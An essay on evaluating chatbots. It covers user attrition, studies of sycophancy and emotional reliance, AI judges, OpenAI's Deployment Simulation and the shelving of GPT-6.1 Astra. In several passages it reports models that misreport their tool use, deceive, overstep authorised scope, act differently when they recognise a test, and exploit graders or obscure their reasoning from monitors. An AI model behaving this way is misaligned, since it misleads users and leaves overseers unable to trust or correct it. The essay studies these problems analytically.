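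Preference training would make the shift worse. At the start, the votes favour neither style. After a year without new users, even fairly mild training on the votes (β = 0.5) would raise a model's share of agreeable answers from 50 to 88 per cent. More of the people who prefer blunt answers would then presumably leave.

Researchers described this loop before chatbots were common. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) shows that a system trained to minimise its average error can start out fair and become unfair, because the people it serves badly leave and no longer count towards the average. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that a remedy has to address whatever drives people away. For instance, making a chatbot equally accurate for everyone wouldn't keep users who leave because they dislike its compliments.

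The best measurements come from *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an Apple study of a voice assistant. It examined one request from each of about 14,000 American users. Reviewers judged whether the assistant's answer had been helpful. After an unhelpful answer, people were less likely to use the assistant again soon. The gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week. The researchers compared similar users making similar requests, but this wasn't a randomised experiment, so other differences between the users could explain some of the gap.

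They also followed new users for several months. Those who soon gave up had made more complicated requests, which the assistant was nearly three times as likely to handle badly. Over time, the new users' requests became as simple as those of established users, partly because some people left and probably also because others learned what the assistant could do. A test based on recent requests would therefore have shown an improvement even if the assistant had stayed the same.

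Xiu and colleagues calculate that a survey of active users could report 68 per cent satisfaction when the true figure is 60, but they assume that dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. With the 3.2-point gap they actually measured, their formula gives an error of less than one point. Repeated bad experiences might produce a much larger gap, but the study doesn't show this. The 20-point gap in the table above is also invented. If 90 per cent of one group and 87 per cent of the other stayed each quarter, the first group would make up only 53 per cent of the audience after a year.

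People leaving can also change an audience in unexpected ways. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) attributes changes in the polarisation of Reddit's Brexit debate to who kept posting, and finds that changes of opinion played little part. Those who returned had tended to join a broad range of discussions, so the debate wasn't simply losing its moderates. Similarly, a chatbot may lose people who find it too cold as well as people who find it too flattering.

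Film studios recruit new viewers for every screening, so the second audience doesn't become more favourable because critics of the first cut have left. Test audiences could still lose critics over several years. Recruiters who look for viewers in cinemas won't meet people who have stopped going, and a firm testing a sequel might require viewers to have enjoyed the original.

A company could measure how much departures have changed its audience by polling the people who left. In the invented example, it could contact all 1,000 original users after a year and ask them to choose between an agreeable answer and a blunt one. If the original users still split evenly while active users split 73 to 27, departures explain the difference. The company would need to offer enough money or make enough calls to reach people with no interest in helping it.

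### Changing what people want

If the 1,000 original users no longer split evenly, some of them have changed their minds. Using the chatbot is one possible reason, and several studies have tried to measure its effect.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature. Of the 4,076 responses, about 1,700 came from exceptionally heavy users and the rest from a random sample. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority in either group considered it a friend. The survey can't show that heavy use caused these feelings. It was also a voluntary pop-up, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

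OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The final analysis included 981 people, who had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so longer use might have made them lonelier, or people who grew lonelier during the trial might have chatted more.

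The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. If an engaging manner readily created dependence, the engaging voice should have produced more of it than text did. It produced less when the researchers adjusted for time spent. But that adjustment makes the result harder to interpret, because the engaging voice itself kept people talking longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

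Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to study whether people would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is fairly good evidence that having personal conversations with an AI makes people more willing to have more of them. A general change in attitudes over the month should have affected all three groups, but people who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed.

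However, the personal group began 11 points keener on AI than the impersonal group, and with about 327 people in each, luck would rarely produce a difference above 7. One possible reason is that the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot may have been especially likely to quit the personal group. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it recorded what people said they would choose rather than whom they talked to.

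*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that actively affirmed people's views with a neutral one in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group. People in that group were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

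The smaller gap appeared early and persisted, so it isn't clear that people's taste for flattery grew with use, and many people like it from the start. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Longer use can even make a friendly chatbot less enjoyable. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a model's internal calculations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. They assigned versions at random to 2,028 British adults, who chatted every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to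 4 points. But these versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship in future.

About 23 per cent of participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that relationship-seeking versions caused this pattern in only one extra person for every 23 who used them, so most of these participants would probably have shown it anyway. The study still gives developers a good reason to measure enjoyment and attachment separately. If attachment brings people back, return visits could rise while enjoyment falls. The trial couldn't test this because its participants had agreed to come back every weekday.

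A chatbot can also change to suit its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A regular user whose chatbot remembers them might therefore be judging a more flattering product than a newcomer sees. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats didn't make people like it more.

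To measure changes in taste, a developer could randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for several months and others not to. Before and after, it should ask everyone, including those who quit, to choose between the same unlabelled answers. The wording of the question matters too. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people asked for their immediate preference tended to choose the original models' answers. When the question also asked them to consider self-discovery, more chose the retrained models' answers, though not a clear majority.

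### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Protests in August 2025 had already led it to reverse one such decision. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Sam Altman appeared on a live podcast, one of the hosts said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to recreate the model on their own computers.

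OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. These users had kept choosing it after OpenAI introduced newer models, so one would expect them to prefer it. We therefore can't tell from their protests whether using GPT-4o had changed what they wanted or whether they had liked it from the beginning.

People who preferred GPT-4o also influenced its successors. OpenAI said it considered feedback from users who liked the model's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the newer models were.

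The protesters argued that they had compared the models and knew which one helped them. One wrote that any model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". People can benefit from a chatbot without being deceived by it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or instructed it to be more critical. Others who were isolated or coping with trauma deliberately sought affirming answers because they found them supportive.

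This is a reasonable argument, and the trials don't refute it. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots did not improve emotional or social health on average, but this was an average over the general public, and a few isolated people could still have benefited. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that socially ostracised or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising their social skills with a friendly chatbot. Johnson also warned that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

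Users are probably the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them, but they are less able to judge whether they would have called a friend if the chatbot hadn't been there. OpenAI could have tested this by letting a random half of the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o keep it for a few more months, and comparing the two groups' wellbeing and contact with other people.

### Replacing people with AI models

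A simulated audience never gets tired or leaves, and it can judge thousands of answers overnight. Developers build AI judges mainly by training a reward model on human comparisons or by giving an ordinary chatbot a rubric, which is a written list of what to reward, often with a few sample verdicts. To make a simulated user, they typically give a model a persona, such as an age, job and opinions, and ask it to write what that person would say.

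A judge trained on the same human preferences as the model it is judging tends to share that model's faults. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, human raters preferred agreement 60 per cent of the time, and strong training raised the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 98 per cent. Suppose a reward model trained on those preferences compares the new model with the old one, always picking the answer with the higher score and splitting ties evenly. It will prefer the new model in 74 per cent of comparisons, while human raters would prefer it in only 55 per cent, because the reward model applies the raters' bias more consistently than they do.

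A rubric can introduce a similar bias even if it never mentions agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with rubrics that played down those values. This shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common, because the researchers had searched for values likely to make a judge reward flattery. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

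They also examined how much bias a judge might learn from people. In 40 to 70 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset, the preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in data from Anthropic and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The 59 per cent is close to the 60 per cent in the muscle example, but the preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A judge that learned to reward agreement only in those cases would do no harm.

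AI judges can match human verdicts closely when the task is well defined. The grader in this study received notes on whether each of the user's claims was valid, then decided whether the answer had agreed inappropriately. It matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 answers, or 92 per cent, and matched an expert panel on 93 per cent of another 99. But the three judges were the study's own researchers, and they had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. The result therefore shows that the grader could apply the researchers' definition of flattery, but not how well it would predict what ordinary users like.

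People's reactions are harder to predict because they depend on more than the text. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people rated the conversations differently depending on whether they had wanted to talk to an AI, but the AI judge rated the conversations as equally empathetic. The judge might be a reliable measure of how empathetic the chatbot's words were, but a simulated audience would have to predict the difference in people's ratings.

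Simulated users can also fail to behave as intended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI to write 3,298 messages from invented people, each meant to put pressure on a chatbot with a particular tactic, such as flattery or hostility. Two other AI models checked 210 of them without knowing the intended tactic. Both models detected it in 76 per cent of the messages they checked, but agreed that it was the main tactic in only 23 per cent. The messages could still be useful for comparing chatbots, since every chatbot received the same ones, but they are weak evidence of how a flattering or hostile person would behave.

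A film studio could test simulated viewers by having them score films that real audiences had already scored. The films would have to be newer than the AI model's training data, because a model that had read the reviews could produce a plausible score without being able to judge an unfinished film. A fair test would include several cuts of the same film, since a simulated audience that can tell a hit from a flop might still fail to predict which ending people will prefer. Only studios and research firms have enough confidential scores to run such a test properly. Goetz, whose firm recruits human viewers, told Maytum in 2021 that films and other content would always need testing on consumers.

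To check a judge, chatbot developers can have it and human raters score the same new answers, then report their agreement separately for cases where the user is wrong. They should repeat the check after each round of training, because a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit faults in the judge that earlier answers didn't expose. The human raters should include people who know the subject. Otherwise the judge could agree perfectly with raters who share the user's mistake.

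## AI tests that do not depend on whether users are pleased

Users' reactions don't reveal every fault in a chatbot. GPT-5.1, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A user who got the right total had no reason to complain. Other faults do serious harm, but to so few people that they barely change an average score. Film studios can mostly ignore both problems, because viewers see the whole product and a bad film rarely injures anyone.

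### A harm that affects seven users in 10,000

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many of them would be ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbot. But mental health professionals told the two reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

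An audience of 300 would include even one person with such signs only about one time in five. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model doubles the rate to 0.14 per cent. The number of users an A/B test needs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real doubling four times out of five. The answer is about 34,000 users in each group, of whom about 24 would show signs with the old model and 48 with the new one.

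| What the test counts | Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% → 0.14% | 34,000 |
| The same signs, rising by half | 0.07% → 0.105% | 112,000 |
| The same doubling, with an imperfect detector | 0.163% → 0.226% | 77,000 |
| Users who approve of the model | 80% → 79.93% | 5.1 million |

The third row assumes a detector that finds 90 per cent of the affected users and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In this row, the false alarms make a doubling in affected users look like a rise of 39 per cent.

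If the company records only approval, as in the last row, the approval rate would fall by just 0.07 points even if every additional affected user switched from approving to disapproving. Some of these users may instead love the model. In March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong, but the people who sent them would presumably have clicked thumbs up.

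ChatGPT has more than enough users for a test with 34,000 people in each group, but the test has to measure the right outcome. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress that spring. An A/B test of the flattering April update could therefore have included millions of people without revealing any effect on their mental health. Expert testers did sense a problem, but only with the update's tone.

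Even an A/B test that measures the right outcome detects harm only after it has harmed users, about 24 of them in this example. Developers therefore have good reason to look for such harm before any user has the model.

### Tests made from hard cases

Developers can test a new model without relying on user approval by giving it conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI did this for an October 2025 update to GPT-5, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. An automated grader checked whether the replies followed OpenAI's guidelines. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new and older models. If a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a clinician can judge whether a reply is safe even if the user dislikes it.

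Clinicians' judgements are an imperfect standard, though. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 per cent of replies, while two people labelling by coin toss would agree on about half.

OpenAI also estimated how much the update reduced bad replies in real use. The middle column below is calculated from the model's published scores before and after the update.

| Area | Fall in bad replies on the hard cases | Estimated fall in real use |
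|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | about 80% |

In two areas, the model improved more on the test than in real use. Regression to the mean may partly explain this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies. Suppose an old and a new model each give a bad reply to a random tenth of difficult messages. If the developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the new model will fail only about a tenth of it and look far safer, even though the two are equally good.

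Hard cases are useful for finding out whether a model can handle a dangerous situation, but they can't show how often it will fail once people are using it. OpenAI warns that error rates on these cases don't represent ordinary traffic.

### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating those rates before release, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

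1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, so that the old model's reply and everything after it disappear.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an AI grader check each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
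5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The last step lets OpenAI find out whether its forecasts for a released model were right.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations across several models in the GPT-5 series, from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The strictest trial was on GPT-5.4 Thinking. On 6 March 2026, before the release, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The figures below come from the April forecasts.

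| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Unsafe replies about mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

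OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the models. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means forecasting 15 or 6.7. But misbehaviour often changes little from one model to the next, and assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5 times on the 20 behaviours, according to the published rates. On the accuracy measure the researchers had registered, the simulation did better than this assumption for 11 behaviours but not overall.

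The simulation did better where behaviour changed. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than the assumption of no change. That comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where assuming no change was bound to be badly wrong. A fairer test is whether the simulation predicted the direction of change. For disallowed content, such as hate or violence, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes over three releases. OpenAI's usual test, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. With small changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the usual test got 16.

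The simulation did worse than the no-change assumption on three of the 11 behaviours that changed most: calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health. The last two are close to the harms that flattering chatbots are suspected of causing. The simulation predicted that the rates of both would fall slightly, but they rose, and replies that encouraged emotional reliance were three times as common as forecast. These forecasts would have wrongly reassured a company that worried about pleasing users too much.

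### Conversations with an earlier model's users

The simulation uses conversations that people had with an earlier model, so it has some of the problems of a test audience. It can't include people who had already given up on ChatGPT or people the new model will attract. It also excludes people who withheld their data, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The simulation stops after one reply from the new model, so it can't show whether a real user would confide more in a warmer model over the next 20 messages. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

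The worst forecasts were wrong mainly because the simulation differed from the real software, and less because the conversations were old. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release, which removes the difference in users, and the largest errors remained. If the simulation had copied the software perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team says it has since fixed the likely main cause. Old conversations could still become a bigger problem if people use a new model in very different ways.

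Simulated conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 30 million. But if 800 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 80 times a week.

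Unsafe replies about mental health are common enough to measure, at 5.2 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4. However, the simulation counts unsafe replies, not their effects on users. To find out whether a model makes more people ill, a developer would still need a trial like the one with 34,000 users in each group.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may recognise a test from its wording or format, and this evaluation awareness can hide faults. If a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of tasks that looked real and in none that looked like tests, a developer could run a million obvious tests without detecting the misbehaviour.

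Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. The model relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Recognising an exam question is often harmless, since a model can't solve a hard problem just by noticing that it is being tested. It is more of a concern in tests of honesty and obedience. In one set of tests designed to reveal scheming, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 26.8 per cent of cases. The rate was 0.018 per cent in real use and 0.007 per cent in the simulation. These figures exclude any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

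Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and changing files. A developer can't safely replay an old task on live systems, because the unreleased model might delete data or leak secrets. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the software's responses. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the team let the second model consult more information, including the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

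When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it cited a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff as part of its evidence on the model's behavior. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects broad claims about a model's alignment that rest on counts of problems in mundane tasks. The arithmetic partly supports this objection, since a serious failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000. Everyday tasks may also give a model few chances to do anything terrible. But the counts are good evidence about faults that are common in everyday work.

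### What outsiders can test

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the models' behaviour in real use.

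Forecasts for the three most recent models were within a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one but often too imprecise to compare two similar models. Williams and colleagues report that predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. These predictions were much less accurate for agent-related behaviours, because the conversations are old and mostly short. About 3 per cent of the sample contained only a greeting.

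Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these also appeared in a ranking by Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that invents high-stakes situations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a second judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

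Even a rough public test gives outsiders some way to check a company's claims. They can run it on any model they can send messages to, without access to anyone's private conversations.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and, without checking back, went beyond what it had been asked to do.

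In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

Users might well have liked GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a database will be pleased if it quickly reports success. They may not discover until much later that it also changed files without permission, so the developer would learn very little from a thumbs up given that day.

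A test that had nothing to do with users' opinions had also delayed the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model in September.

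These cases show that a test can stop or delay a commercially important release even when the product is more capable than the last one, but not that the tests were accurate. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't compare the test results with how the model would have behaved in public use, just as a studio can't learn how a film would have sold with an ending it abandoned.

### Optimising for a safety test

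Developers can optimise for these tests, just as they can for user approval. OpenAI says its guidelines on sensitive conversations help it teach its models and track their performance. This is sensible, since a company should train its models to do what the company considers right. But if the guidelines overlook a kind of harmful reply, the training won't prevent it and the test won't detect it.

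Deployment Simulation has a similar weakness. If OpenAI kept changing a model until the simulation predicted low rates of misbehaviour, the final forecast would probably be too low, as with any test that a developer reuses, and the model might have learned to exploit the AI graders' faults. For deception and other misaligned behaviour, the graders rely partly on the new model's written reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better on alignment tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Detected deception might therefore fall because the model deceives people less often or because the graders catch it less often.

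Someone also has to choose what to measure and how bad a result must be to stop a release. A film studio can ignore a poor score, and an AI company can set a low bar or change it after seeing the results. As a partial remedy, a company could build on the registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 by publishing its forecasts and its threshold for stopping the release before the final test, and the real rates afterwards. This would have exposed the threefold error in OpenAI's forecast of emotional reliance.
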